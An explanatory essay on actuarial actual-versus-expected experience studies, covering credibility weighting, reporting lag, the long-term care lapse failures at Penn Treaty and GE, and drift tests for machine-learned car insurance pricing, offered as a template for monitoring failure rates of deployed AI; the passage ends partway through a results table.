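# Actual-versus-expected experience studies as a template for monitoring deployed AI

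## How actuaries compare actual and expected events

An experience study periodically compares the events that occurred in a defined population with those a table or model predicted. Life insurers run such studies on deaths and on lapses (policies that customers stop paying for), health insurers on medical claims, and pension funds on how long their retirees live. Actuaries usually report the result as the A/E ratio, which is actual events divided by expected events, written as a percentage. A ratio of 100% means the assumption matched experience. A life insurer whose ratio for deaths is 120% has had a fifth more deaths than its table predicted and has probably been charging too little.

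Developers of AI systems are in a somewhat similar position. They release a model with a belief, sometimes a written forecast, about how often it will do something harmful or useless, and then very large numbers of people use it. To check that belief as an insurer checks a mortality table, they would need a defined event, a count of the use in which the event could have occurred, an expected rate fixed beforehand, and a rule for acting when the actual and expected numbers of events differ. Insurers have worked out each of these in detail, and much of what carries over to AI depends on that detail.

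### From a population to a ratio

*Experience Study Calculations* (Atkinson and McGarry, 2016), a manual from the US-based Society of Actuaries, separates events that remove a person from the population, such as death or the surrender of a policy, from events that can recur, such as a medical claim. A death rate is a probability, so it cannot exceed one, but a claim rate can because one patient may claim five times in a year. An AI model's failures are like claims because the model stays in service after an error and may repeat it in the next reply.

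After defining the event, the actuary chooses the population and the study period, usually one or more calendar years, and adds up the exposure. Exposure is the amount of risk observed, and it is the denominator of the rate. Someone who is in the study for a whole year of age contributes one life-year, and someone who leaves early contributes a fraction. For example, a pensioner who turned 67 on 3 July 2012 and withdrew on 21 October contributes 110 days out of 365, or 0.301. Someone who dies contributes the full year, so that the death rate doesn't depend on when in the year deaths occur and can't exceed one.

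The actuary then divides the population into cells, subgroups that each have their own expected rate, such as women aged 65 or smokers in the third year of a policy. A large study can have thousands of cells. But the number of cells grows much faster than the data, and Atkinson and McGarry say there is rarely enough data for a credible study that splits people by more than four or five attributes at once.

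Each cell needs an expected rate, and the source of that rate is the baseline. For deaths it is normally an industry table pooled from many companies, although some industry studies, according to Purushotham (2025), in *Experience Studies Enter a New Era for Life Insurance*, rest on data more than a decade old. The rest is arithmetic:

expected events in a cell = exposure × expected rate

A/E = total actual events ÷ total expected events

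Actuaries sum the actual and expected events across all cells, then divide total actual by total expected. The result equals the average of the cells' ratios weighted by expected events, so a cell with only half an expected death has little effect on the overall ratio.

Atkinson and McGarry illustrate this with a study that follows 994 healthy female pensioners, all aged 65 at the start, from 1 January 2010 until 1 January 2014. The expected rates come from RP2000, a standard American table of pensioner mortality.

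| Age | Exposure (life-years) | Expected rate | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 496.5 | 0.01036 | 5.1 | 4 | 77.7% |
| 66 | 986.0 | 0.01141 | 11.3 | 8 | 71.1% |
| 67 | 973.0 | 0.01254 | 12.2 | 9 | 73.8% |
| 68 | 959.0 | 0.01377 | 13.2 | 10 | 75.7% |
| 69 | 475.5 | 0.01515 | 7.2 | 5 | 69.4% |
| All | 3,890.0 | 0.01260 | 49.0 | 36 | 73.5% |

The study had 988 women at their 66th birthday, and four of them withdrew during the year. If they withdrew halfway through the year on average, the group loses two life-years and 986 remain. Multiplying 986 by the RP2000 death rate for that age, 0.01141, gives 11.3 expected deaths, but only eight occurred. Over all five ages, the table predicted 49.0 deaths and 36 women died, an A/E ratio of 73.5%. Atkinson and McGarry suggest that 73% of the RP2000 rates may be a reasonable best estimate for projecting this group's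 future mortality.

### Deaths and dollars

Weighting each of the same 36 deaths by the benefit attached to it gives an actual total of $50,600 against an expected total of $73,600, and the A/E ratio falls to 68.7%. The average benefit in the group was $1,500 at the start, but the women who died had benefits averaging about $1,400.

Whether to count lives or money depends on the purpose of the study. Counting lives suits a fund that wants to know how long its members live, while counting money is better for forecasting payments. Most studies weight by amount, which means one very large claim can skew the whole result. Atkinson and McGarry advise computing both figures and investigating any wide gap. Such a gap usually means either that a few big amounts have distorted the total or that people with large policies really do behave differently.

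For an AI developer, the severity of an error corresponds to the benefit amount on an insurance policy. If every false statement in a chatbot's replies counts once, a wrong film date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. Weighting by harm fixes this, but somebody must put a number on each harm, whereas an insurer can read the amount from the policy. With weighting, a single disaster may also outweigh everything else in the period.

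### How much of the gap is chance

Even if the RP2000 rates were exactly right for these women, not every such group would have 49 deaths. The usual model for a count of independent events is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a count with mean 49 has a standard deviation of 7. The observed 36 deaths are 13 below the mean, a little under two standard deviations.

An exact interval is more careful. Its lower end is the mean at which a count of 36 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the mean at which a count of 36 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Those means are about 25 and 50 deaths. Dividing them by the 49.0 expected deaths gives a 95% interval for the A/E ratio of roughly 51% to 102%. The interval just includes 100%, so a correct table could, with slightly bad luck, have produced an apparent shortfall of more than a quarter.

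Chance affects the ratio of actual to expected events less when there are more events, and real studies have many. A Society of Actuaries study of American pension plans in financial distress covered 3,133,131 life-years and 116,434 deaths between 2009 and 2014. With that many deaths, chance alone moves the overall ratio by only about half of one per cent either way, though the ratio for any one cell is much less certain.

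A Poisson interval assumes that events are independent. Deaths among pensioners violate this assumption in a severe influenza winter. A faulty update to an AI model violates it much more seriously, because the same error can then appear in many conversations on the same afternoon. An interval computed from those errors would be far too narrow.

### Credibility

An interval is of limited help to an insurer that has to put one number into next year's price. For that, actuaries use credibility: the weight that a body of experience deserves against the prior assumption, given how many events it contains. Pogrebivsky (2017), in *Credibility Educational Resource for Pension Actuaries*, introduces the idea with two drivers. Jack has had two accidents in five years and Jill has had none, while the average for all of the insurer's drivers is 0.05 accidents a year. On their own records Jack would pay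 eight times the average and Jill nothing. Charging both the average would throw away what the insurer knows about them. The actuary blends the two sources:

blended A/E = Z × observed A/E + (1 − Z) × 100%

Z is the weight on the group's own experience and runs from 0 to 1. The most widely used way to set it, the limited-fluctuation method, gives full weight once the observed rate has a 90% chance of lying within 5% of the true one. Atkinson (2019) derives the threshold in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*. A Poisson count with mean n has a standard deviation of √n, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. Setting 1.645√n = 0.05n gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 events. Below the threshold, Z is √(n/1,082), which keeps the random error of the blended figure at the level it would have with 1,082 events.

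With 36 deaths among the pensioners, Z is √(36/1,082), or 0.18. The blended ratio is 0.18 × 73.5% + 0.82 × 100%, or about 95%. So the manual's 73% illustrates the arithmetic but would be a rash assumption for a real fund of this size. The US tax authority's 2017 pension rules are even stricter. Atkinson reports that a plan with fewer than 100 deaths must use the official mortality table unaltered.

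In a larger example from Pogrebivsky, a pension plan had 352 deaths and an A/E ratio by amount of 157%. Full weight would have required 2,352 deaths, because benefits varied so much in size and the example uses a 95% confidence level. The plan's own experience therefore received a weight of 0.387, which lowered the ratio to a blended 122%.

Actuaries openly acknowledge the method's defects. The theory does not determine the choice of 90% or 5%. Canadian guidance for life insurers, which Pogrebivsky cites, keeps the 90% but narrows the margin to 3%, which raises the threshold to 3,007 deaths. Under that rule, the 36 deaths would leave the blended ratio at about 97%. The formula also ignores the quality of the prior assumption, so an excellent table and a rough guess receive the same weight. Atkinson adds that results may be distorted when no suitable prior exists, as with a new type of insurance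 cover. Developers of AI products often lack a suitable prior too.

An insurer needs more deaths to earn full weight when actuaries count dollars instead of policies. *Credibility Theory Practices* (Klugman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to mortality data from ten life insurers. One company had three deaths and an A/E ratio of 51.6%. That ratio got a weight of only 0.044, so the company's blended ratio was 82.4%, close to the ten-company figure of 83.8%. Another company had 1,988 deaths, which was enough for full weight when the study counted policies. When it counted dollars, the company's weight dropped to 0.236, because policy sizes vary widely and make dollar totals more erratic.

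Credibility weighting can also hide a safety problem. If the 36 events were harmful replies and the developer had expected 20, the A/E ratio would be 180%, with a Poisson interval of about 126% to 249%. The whole interval is well above 100%, so either something has changed or the forecast was wrong. Yet the limited-fluctuation weight would still be 0.18, which gives a blended ratio of only 115%. That figure may be sensible for a budget, but it is close to useless as an alarm because it obscures a difference that was already clear from the raw count. A monitoring rule should use the interval, leaving the blended figure for planning.

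Hans Bühlmann published an alternative in 1967 with a better theoretical footing. It sets Z = N/(N + K), where N is the amount of experience and K is the average variance within groups divided by the variance between the groups' true means. The more insurers differ, the smaller K is, and the more weight each company's own record gets relative to the average of all companies. Estimating K is difficult because a company needs its competitors' policy records, which are confidential. The gain may also be modest, since Klugman and colleagues found the simpler method just as effective at predicting A/E ratios by count for their ten companies. An AI developer with thousands of business customers on one model could treat each customer as a group, and would at least have the records for all of them in its own logs.

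### When no events have occurred

Some of the failures that developers most want to prevent have never appeared in their records. The A/E ratio is then zero however small the exposure, and Poisson arithmetic on the ratio can't show how high the true rate might be. An upper bound on the probability is more useful. If an event has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

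Ten thousand conversations without an incident thus leave a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the incident rate. On a service that handles a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 300 incidents daily. By the same rule, Jill's five years without an accident give an upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 accidents a year. This is above the 0.4 that Jack recorded, so her record alone doesn't show that her underlying rate is lower than his.

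When no events occur, dividing the rule's upper bound of 3 by the expected count gives an upper bound on A/E. If the baseline predicted one event in the period, a count of zero is compatible with a rate three times as high as the forecast. A count of zero begins to show that the system is doing better than expected only when the baseline predicted more than three events.

### Late reports

The comparisons described so far assume that all the events have been reported, which is seldom true. The delay between an event and its appearance in the data, called the reporting lag, can be long in insurance. Atkinson and McGarry describe death claims that arrive years late because the family did not know a policy existed, and disability claims that people don't file until the contract's waiting period ends. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2020) published its study of pensioner deaths in 2012–2017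 three years after the period closed because some of the data did not reach it until late 2019.

Reporting lag makes a recent A/E ratio too low, because an insurer knows its exposure soon after the period ends but is still receiving claims. A new product therefore looks safer than it is. Insurers ordinarily wait before counting claims. For deaths in 2016, Atkinson and McGarry suggest collecting the claims at the end of September 2017. Insurers can also estimate how many claims have occurred but are still unreported. If past studies showed that only 80% of deaths are on file by the time of counting, the 36 recorded deaths would imply about 45, and the ratio would rise from 73.5% to 92%. This adjustment closes most of the gap to 100%, but its accuracy depends on the 80% estimate.

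Estimates of this sort work when the lag is stable, which it was not in Australia. Many members of group pension funds there did not know they had disability insurance through the fund, so they did not claim. Word spread in the early 2010s, and within about two years many of them claimed retroactively. Insurers and reinsurers had not accounted for these claims when setting premiums, and they lost more than a billion Australian dollars. Users of an AI system can be equally slow to recognise that they have been harmed. Someone who acts on bad tax advice from a chatbot may learn of the mistake only when the tax authorities write, or may never connect the problem to the chatbot's advice.

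### Changing the assumption or finding the cause

If a deviation remains after these checks, the actuary can change the assumption, as is routine in pensions. State law requires the Wisconsin Retirement System (2024) to study its assumptions in depth every three years, and it adjusts them to basic trends in experience while ignoring random year-to-year changes. Adjustments made for the valuation at the end of 2021 affected contribution rates in 2023. Pogrebivsky's rule of thumb is to use three to five years of data, which is long enough to dilute one unusual year and recent enough to describe the current members.

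The actuary can also look for the cause of a change in the overall ratio. The company may now insure different people (mix shift), or the risk within each cell may have changed (real drift), and these call for different remedies. The choice of cells matters for telling them apart. *Beyond Actual to Table*, a paper from the Society of Actuaries, warns that companies often combine unlike segments to gain volume, which distorts the ratio. Insurance Portal's *Mortality experience actual to expected ratios down considerably* reported an overall ratio of 92.3% for Canadian individual life insurance over the latest five years, but the ratio was consistently lower for whole-life policies that share in the insurer's profits than for those that do not. Applying 92.3% to both kinds would overstate the ratio for the first and understate it for the second.

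Insurers have good reason to lean towards changing the assumption. A pension fund, for example, can do very little about when its members die, and it must have enough money if they live longer than expected. An AI developer, by contrast, built the system whose failures it is counting, and can retrain, restrict or withdraw it. If the developer responds to every bad quarter by raising the expected rate, the A/E ratio returns to 100% each time while users come to more harm. An AI version of the method therefore needs both a forecast and a limit, the highest rate the developer will tolerate, which should not change with experience. It also needs a trigger, a rule set in advance that ties the size of a deviation to an action, because after the event there will always be a plausible case for waiting another month.

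### The same elements for an AI system

An AI developer has an advantage over an insurer because its servers log use in far more detail than any insurer can observe a life. The difficulties are mainly in counting the actual events (the numerator) and setting the baseline. A death needs little interpretation, but a grader (a model or person that labels whether an output contains the behaviour in question) can miss the behaviour or report it when it is absent. For an open-ended model, a general-purpose system whose tasks and possible failures nobody can list in advance, some important events will have no definition until after they occur.

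| Element | Mortality study | Deployed AI model | How hard to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A death | A named behaviour, such as an invented legal citation, that a grader labels | Hard: graders err, and some failures are not on any list |
| Population and period | Policies in force over some calendar years | One version of a model while it is in service | Moderate: a version may not last long enough to study |
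| Exposure | Life-years | Assistant turns, conversations or completed tasks | Easy to count, though the choice of unit affects the rate |
| Cell | Age, sex, smoking | Type of task, language, kind of user | Moderate: someone must classify the use |
| Baseline | Industry table | The previous model, human performance or a forecast made before release | Hard: new uses have no past rate |
| Credibility | About 1,082 deaths for full weight | The same arithmetic, if failures are independent | Easy for common failures, hard for rare ones |
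| Reporting lag | Months, sometimes years | Short for a graded transcript; unknown for harm that follows the conversation | Hard outside the developer's own logs |
| Trigger | Scheduled review and a new assumption | A set deviation that leads to investigation, restriction or withdrawal | Easy to write, costly to obey |

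## Long-term care insurance and the lapse assumption that failed

American long-term care insurance pays for help in old age at home, in an assisted living facility or in a nursing home. A typical policy begins to pay when the holder has severe cognitive impairment, or needs help for at least 90 days with two or more everyday activities such as dressing, bathing and eating. Eaton (2016), in *Long-Term Care Insurance*, a pricing study for the Society of Actuaries, put a typical nursing-home stay at 25 months and $7,700 a month, or more than $190,000 in total.

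Many customers bought their policies in their fifties or sixties and did not claim until their eighties. Insurers marketed the premiums as level for life, but the contracts allowed increases if they applied to everyone in the state with the same policy, and state regulators could refuse them. To set the premium, actuaries had to estimate how many customers would still hold their policies decades later, and their estimates were far too low.

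### Why insurers counted on lapses

A level premium more than covers the claims of a 60-year-old but falls far short of those of an 85-year-old, so the insurer invests the early surplus and draws on it later. Policies that qualify for US tax relief have no cash surrender value, so a customer who stops paying after 12 years forfeits the money the insurer had set aside for their old age. Insurers expected many such lapses and charged everyone less because of them. Lapses are profitable when they come after the insurer has recovered its selling costs and before the customer needs care. First-year lapses are less profitable because agents' commissions averaged 70% of the first year's premium in 2000.

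If 5% of customers lapse each year, about 358 of 1,000 policies (1,000 × 0.95²⁰) remain after 20 years, ignoring deaths. At 1% a year, about 818 remain. An insurer that priced for 5% and experienced 1% would have 2.3 times as many customers left to claim as it had planned for. Those customers would also pay more premiums in total, but each premium would be too small because the insurer had counted on money from lapses that never happened.

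The table gives the number of policies remaining from an initial 1,000, again before subtracting deaths. The 2.8% and 0.7% columns use the long-run lapse rates that insurers assumed in 2000 and 2014.

| Years since sale | 5% a year | 2.8% a year | 1% a year | 0.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 972 | 990 | 993 |
| 10 | 599 | 753 | 904 | 932 |
| 20 | 358 | 567 | 818 | 869 |
| 30 | 215 | 427 | 740 | 810 |

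After one year, the difference between a 5% and a 1% lapse rate is 40 policies in 1,000, which costs the insurer very little. Most of the cost comes in the third decade, when the remaining customers are old enough to claim.

### The rates insurers assumed

The assumed rates come from six companies that Eaton surveyed. For policies priced in 2000, the companies expected 8.5% of customers to lapse in the first year and 2.8% a year in the long run. They cut the long-run rate to 1.1% by 2007 and to 0.7% by 2014, because actual lapses were much lower than expected. If 0.7% is right, the A/E ratio for long-run lapses against the 2000 assumption is 25%. Deaths were also fewer than expected, which left still more people alive to claim. The companies cut their mortality assumption by 10% between 2000 and 2007 and by another 20% by 2014.

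The original lapse rates came from other products. Eaton says insurers took them from annuities, while Broker World's *Reflecting On Rates* says they came from health insurance. Either way, actuaries had a table based on plenty of experience, but with customers who had different reasons to keep their policies.

Evidence from long-term care policies themselves arrived slowly. According to ThinkAdvisor's *LTC Claims Doubled From 2001 To 2005, SOA Finds* (2008), the Society of Actuaries put the voluntary lapse rate at 7.4% in a 2002 report and at 5.5% in a later study with data up to 2005. Both figures are above 2.8%, probably because they mix new policies, which lapse often, with old ones, which rarely do. An actuary who compared either average with the long-run assumption would have seen no problem. In 2015 LIMRA, an insurance research group, still found very low long-run lapse rates in a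 ten-year study with the Society. The next study by LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries (2021) covered lapses and deaths only up to 2016, so its newest data were about five years old when insurers received it.

### Penn Treaty

Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania insurer that helped create the long-term care insurance market, had about 250,000 policies and $363 million in annual premiums at its peak in 2000, according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). By 2001 its claims were higher than expected. The company concluded that it had misjudged how many customers would keep their policies, how often they would claim and for how long, so its reserves (the money held against future claims) were too low. Raising them pushed its capital below the level at which regulators step in. It stopped selling policies for six months, added $125 million to reserves in 2001 and $83 million in 2002, and asked state regulators to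 let it raise premiums on its old policies. In *Consedine v. Penn Treaty Network America Insurance*, Judge Mary Hannah Leavitt (2012) described what happened to those requests.

| Year of request | Average increase requested | Share of the increases approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 92% |
| 2003 | 16% | 80% |
| 2005 | 23% | 66% |
| 2006 | 37% | 54% |

Penn Treaty's later requests for premium increases partly repeated ones that regulators had already refused, so the company had changed its assumptions fairly promptly and the delay came afterwards. Leavitt found that regulators in several large states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania itself, had denied, delayed or limited increases that the actuarial evidence justified. South Dakota and Virginia approved their increases, and customers in South Dakota ended up subsidising customers in Pennsylvania.

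Delay makes the eventual premium increase larger, because fewer premiums remain to cover the shortfall. Suppose each policy is $10,000 short. Ignoring interest, deaths and lapses, the insurer needs an extra $500 a year if customers have 20 years of premiums left, and $1,000 a year if they have ten. Premiums on Penn Treaty's old policies averaged about $2,200 a year in 2011, so those increases would be 23% and 45%.

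Price also affected lapses. Leavitt found that customers had probably kept their old policies because they could not buy similar cover as cheaply elsewhere. An underpriced policy therefore tends to have fewer lapses, which makes the underpricing worse. Raising the premium doesn't simply reverse this, because healthy customers are the most likely to leave. Penn Treaty's actuaries allowed for 5% higher claim costs for this reason.

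Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner took control of the company in January 2009 and asked to liquidate it that October. Leavitt refused in 2012, partly because the commissioner had stopped seeking premium increases and had discouraged other states from granting them. She approved the liquidation in March 2017 with the consent of the company's board, affecting 76,000 policyholders. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that by then the company needed further premium increases averaging more than 300%. A customer paying $2,200 a year would have had to pay at least $8,800.

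### General Electric

General Electric (GE) reinsured long-term care policies, meaning it took on risk from the insurers that had sold them. It left most of its insurance business in the mid-2000s but kept long-term care policies that, according to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2020), it could not sell without substantial losses. By January 2018, it was reinsuring about 300,000 of them.

GE tested its reserves every year. As GE (2018) explained to investors, accounting rules kept the original assumptions locked as long as reserves and future premiums were enough to cover expected claims. GE would therefore record no change if it narrowly passed a test but an immediate loss if it narrowly failed.

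Cooley PubCo's account of findings by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, describes how managers responded when claims were higher than expected in 2015. Leaders of the insurance unit, under pressure to avoid losses, lowered their forecast of future claim costs, in part by assuming that unspecified medical advances would keep policyholders healthier. Claims worsened again in 2016, and the test showed a shortfall of $178 million. Managers then changed the valuation date for some assumptions, projecting data from the end of 2015 forward nine months without using the claim costs received in 2016. The shortfall became a surplus of $86 million. An actuary had questioned whether the assumptions about future claims were supportable, but the unit did not follow up.

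In 2017 GE rebuilt its claim projections from scratch. As a result, it took a charge of $9.5 billion before tax ($6.2 billion after tax) and planned to put about $15 billion into the insurance business over seven years. GE attributed the charge mainly to the cost of claims, so its case is better evidence about delay than about lapses. In 2020 it paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that also covered its power business. The SEC alleged that GE had misled investors by leaving out what it knew, had kept inadequate books and records, and had weak controls over accounting and disclosures, but did not allege that GE had misstated its past accounts.

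A later revision shows how much reserves can depend on a single assumption. GE (2019) lowered its assumed rate of improvement in policyholders' health from 1.6% to 1.25% a year and shortened the period of improvement for some policies. Together, these changes added $1.2 billion to reserves.

### Why the corrections came so late

Insurers' main defence is that they had very little data when they set prices. The Society of Actuaries' *Long-term care* (1997) described actuaries pricing the product "with little reliable data for claims, persistency, and other elements" (persistency is the tendency of customers to keep their policies). Eaton estimates that by 2014 insurers had 70 times as much claims experience at the oldest ages as in 2000. Leavitt accepted that Penn Treaty's old prices had been reasonable given the information then available. Jesse Slome, who heads a trade association for the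 product, makes the same defence in InsuranceNewsNet's *Birth of LTCi*.

This defence is good for claims but weaker for lapses, which are far more common. At a 2.8% lapse rate, an insurer with 250,000 policies would expect 7,000 lapses a year, well above the 1,082 events that the usual credibility formula requires. Even 1,000 policies would have been informative. If an actuary expected 28 lapses and saw seven, the 95% interval for the A/E ratio would run from about 10% to 52%. However, the long-run rate applies only to policies that customers have held for several years, and a fast-growing insurer has few of those.

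Too little data can't be the whole explanation, though. Using the information available in 2000, Eaton modelled a 40% chance that policies priced that year would need a premium increase. The model gives the 2.8% lapse rate the uncertainty of an estimate based on 1,900 observations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.38 percentage points. A true rate of 0.7%, roughly what happened, would be more than five standard deviations below the assumption and so practically impossible under the model. The model's uncertainty reflects a limited number of observations, but the larger error was borrowing a rate from another product.

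Claims were few and slow to mature. At Penn Treaty, 71% of the value of projected future claims came from policies older than 16 years, for which there was little reliable experience. Two actuarial firms used the same claims data but valued those future claims at $4.1 billion and $2.7–2.9 billion. One of the actuaries behind the higher figure treated 13 to 15 claims in a cell as credible, although the usual formula would give 14 claims a weight of only 0.11. The opposing actuary said the projection had turned an extra $63 million in claims paid over 42 months into $1.7 billion. A colleague of the first actuary testified that it might take another ten years of experience to tell which of two scenarios was correct. GE had a similar problem with one group of policies, where about 40% of all claims ever made at ages 80 and above had arrived in the two years before its 2018 announcement.

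Incentives made the problem worse from the start. In 2000 the most expensive policies cost twice as much as the cheapest, and an insurer that assumed few lapses would have had to charge more than its competitors. The clearest example of these incentives is GE in 2015 and 2016, when managers saw claims worsen and chose more optimistic forecasts. This was easier because nobody could yet prove an optimistic forecast of claims in the 2040s wrong. State regulators also had a reason to delay premium increases, since approving one angered current policyholders while refusing one moved the cost into the future.

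### Higher premiums and losses that continue

US insurance regulators agreed on a model rule in 2000 that in effect made insurers add a margin to new premiums in case experience turned out worse than expected. The rule first took effect in Idaho in July 2001, all but nine states slowly followed, and several more years passed before all insurers had approval for policies under it (American Academy of Actuaries, 2019). By 2014, new policies cost on average 2.15 times as much as in 2000. Holders of older policies faced premium increases of 25% to 100% in a single year, often more than once.

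The old policies are still causing losses. Another Pennsylvania insurer, Senior Health Insurance Company of Pennsylvania, became insolvent, and the state Supreme Court upheld its rescue plan in an opinion by Chief Justice Todd (2024). GE's successor, the aircraft engine maker GE Aerospace (2026), still includes a note on insurance liabilities in its annual report and lists possible further payments into the insurance business among its risks.

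No experience study in the 1990s, however large, could have confirmed the assumptions about claims at age 85, because most customers were decades younger. Insurers could have checked lapses much earlier, and lapses helped determine how many claims would follow. An AI developer can likewise count wrong drug doses in a chatbot's replies within days, but if years of use weaken people's own skills, the developer may have replaced the model several times before anyone can measure the loss. A low number of complaints in the first months is almost no evidence about such an effect. The developer would need to find something measurable that comes earlier, such as how often users stop checking the answers, and test whether it predicts the later harm.

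At GE, managers could change the test after seeing the result, so measuring earlier would not have been enough. GE's internal auditors found that the 2016 change lacked formal oversight and approval, and that the company had not adequately documented its reasons. A developer that monitors its own models should therefore have someone outside the product team approve any change to the expected rate or the counting method. It should also put the reasons in writing and publish the result under the old method beside the new one.

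## Monitoring a machine-learned insurance price

Car insurers can test their assumptions much sooner than sellers of long-term care policies. Cover usually lasts a year, so an insurer can compare predicted with actual claims within a year or two of setting the price. Many insurers base that price on a statistical model fitted to past claims. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) develops tests for deciding when such a model needs replacing.

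The model predicts claim frequency, the expected number of claims per year of cover, from facts such as the driver's age, the car's power, the region and the driver's past claims. Claim frequency suits an A/E study well because a claim is a definite event and the policy dates give the exposure. The model also supplies an expected rate for every policy, so the actuary needs no separate table.

Insurers often update their pricing models on a fixed schedule, every year or two. Brauer and colleagues object that this wastes work on models that still perform well and responds slowly when a model stops performing well. Refitting can also change individual customers' prices sharply, partly because of statistical noise. In their example, an insurer builds a model in 2024 from the claims of 2020–2023 and uses it for 2025 prices. During 2025, when the 2024 claims are available, the insurer tests the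 model on them and decides whether to keep it for 2026.

### Mix shift and real drift

Suppose 90% of policies belong to drivers who make 5 claims a year per 1,000 policies, and 10% belong to drivers who make 55. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 per 1,000. If the riskier group grows to 30% of policies, the overall rate doubles to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 55 = 20, although neither group's claim rate has changed. This is mix shift, which Brauer and colleagues call virtual drift. If the mix stayed the same and the riskier group's rate rose from 55 to 155, the overall rate would also reach 20, but that would be real drift.

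An actuary who compared the new rate of 20 with the old 10 would report an A/E ratio of 200%. Applying each group's expected rate to the new mix gives 100%, which is correct because the assumptions still hold. The insurer can make this correction only if it has recorded whatever separates the groups. Otherwise, it can't tell a shift in mix from real drift.

The distinction matters because real drift calls for a new model and mix shift often doesn't. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared responses on simulated data streams. After one case of real drift, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. After a pure mix shift, retraining on 2,000 newly labelled examples raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Common detectors could not distinguish the two. Those that tracked a model's errors also raised alarms after pure mix shifts, while one that compared only the inputs missed every case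 of real drift.

Monitoring the inputs is still useful as an early warning because it needs no outcomes and works almost immediately, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. Detecting real drift has to wait for outcomes. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 records, his method detected real drift exactly 1,000 records later.

### Errors that cancel

A model's total A/E ratio can be 100% even when its predictions are wrong for every group. Suppose it predicts 100 claims from each of two groups, and they make 120 and 80. The total matches the predicted 200, but each group is two standard deviations from its prediction, and the second group is paying for the first group's extra claims.

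Such errors may stop cancelling out. A competitor with better prices can attract the overcharged drivers, leaving the insurer with a larger share of undercharged ones. If the insurer now expects 150 claims from undercharged drivers and 50 from overcharged drivers, it will get 180 and 40. This change in mix raises the total A/E ratio to 110%, although the two groups' own ratios are still 120% and 80%.

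Calculating the ratio for each group would reveal the problem, if the actuary knew which groups to compare. The French motor data that Brauer and colleagues used have nine rating factors. Even with two levels each, these factors make 512 cells, with about five claims per cell in the test data. Their tools avoid dividing the data this way by sorting policies by predicted rate.

### What the other measures detect

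**Deviance loss** scores every prediction separately, so errors in opposite directions add up. For claim counts it is

loss = 2 × (μ − y + y ln(y/μ))

where μ is the predicted number and y the actual number. When there are no claims, the loss is 2μ. In the two-group example, the group with 120 claims scores 3.8 and the group with 80 scores 4.3, while the combined total scores zero. If the predictions were right, chance would produce a sum of 8.1 or more only about 2% of the time.

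The raw score works poorly as an alarm, though, because it is sensitive to outliers and has no fixed scale across datasets. Most of the score also comes from chance variation in claims. The paper's researchers simulated the claims, so they knew the true model. On the test data, that model still scores 41.9 (in hundredths), compared with 44.1 for charging every driver the same rate.

**Murphy's decomposition** separates that luck from the model's faults:

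loss = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the loss from predicting the average for everyone. Discrimination is the reduction in loss from telling high risks from low ones, after correcting the price levels. Miscalibration is the extra loss from leaving those levels uncorrected. The fitted model's loss is roughly 44.1 − 2.3 + 0.2 = 42.0. Brauer and colleagues divide miscalibration into a global part, which one simple adjustment to all the predictions would remove, and a local part, which would remain.

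**Auto-calibration** means that policies with the same predicted claim rate actually claim at that rate on average. Drivers predicted at 5% should average five claims per 100 years of cover, and drivers predicted at 15% should average 15. The groups with 120 and 80 claims would violate auto-calibration if their predicted rates differed.

To test the price's calibration, the actuary fits a curve of actual against predicted claims, constrained never to fall, and uses it to measure miscalibration. The curve also fits noise, so the actuary repeats the calculation on many sets of claims simulated as if the predictions were correct. The p-value is the share of simulations with at least as much miscalibration as the real data.

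**The Gini score** measures how well the model ranks policies by risk. The actuary sorts policies from the highest predicted rate to the lowest and plots the cumulative share of all claims. The score is the area between this curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for a perfect ordering. It is about 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The score doesn't change if every price doubles, but it falls if drivers the model ranks as safe start having more accidents than those it ranks as risky. Even the true model scores only 0.29 on the test data, so it is more useful to compare a model's score with its own earlier score than with 1.

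*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) applied several of these measures to the real French claims. The test policies had 7.35 claims per 100 years of cover.

| Pricing model | Predicted claims per 100 years | A/E | Reduction in deviance loss | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 7.36 | 99.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Conventional regression | 7.40 | 99.3% | 5.3% | not reported |
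| Neural network | 7.31 | 100.5% | 7.0% | 0.357 |
| Boosted decision trees | 7.38 | 99.6% | 7.5% | 0.367 |

The model with the A/E ratio closest to 100% does not distinguish between drivers at all. All four ratios are well within the range expected from chance, so the total A/E ratio gives no reason to prefer any of these models.

The calibration and ranking tests use only the predicted rate and the outcome. If the groups with 120 and 80 claims had the same predicted rate, their errors would cancel at that rate and neither test would detect them. An insurer therefore still needs A/E ratios by age, region and other factors that it has reason to worry about.

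### Tests with simulated drift

Brauer and colleagues kept the real French policies but simulated the claims so that they would know the right answer in advance. They treated one regression model as the truth and drew claims from it. They then fitted a simpler model, which lacked population density and one interaction between factors, on 610,206 policies and held back 67,801 for testing.

The test policies had 2,587 claims, or 7.19 per 100 years of cover, against a predicted 7.39. The A/E ratio was therefore 97%, with a Poisson interval of about 94% to 101%. The auto-calibration test gave a p-value of 0.56, so the gap is consistent with chance.

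The researchers then changed the true claim rates while keeping the policies and the fitted model the same. In one scenario, every rate rose by 10%. In three others, rates rose only for drivers over 30, with larger increases for older drivers.

| Change in true claim rates | Ranking test | Global calibration | Local calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| All drivers +10% | 0.72 | below 0.001 | 0.29 |
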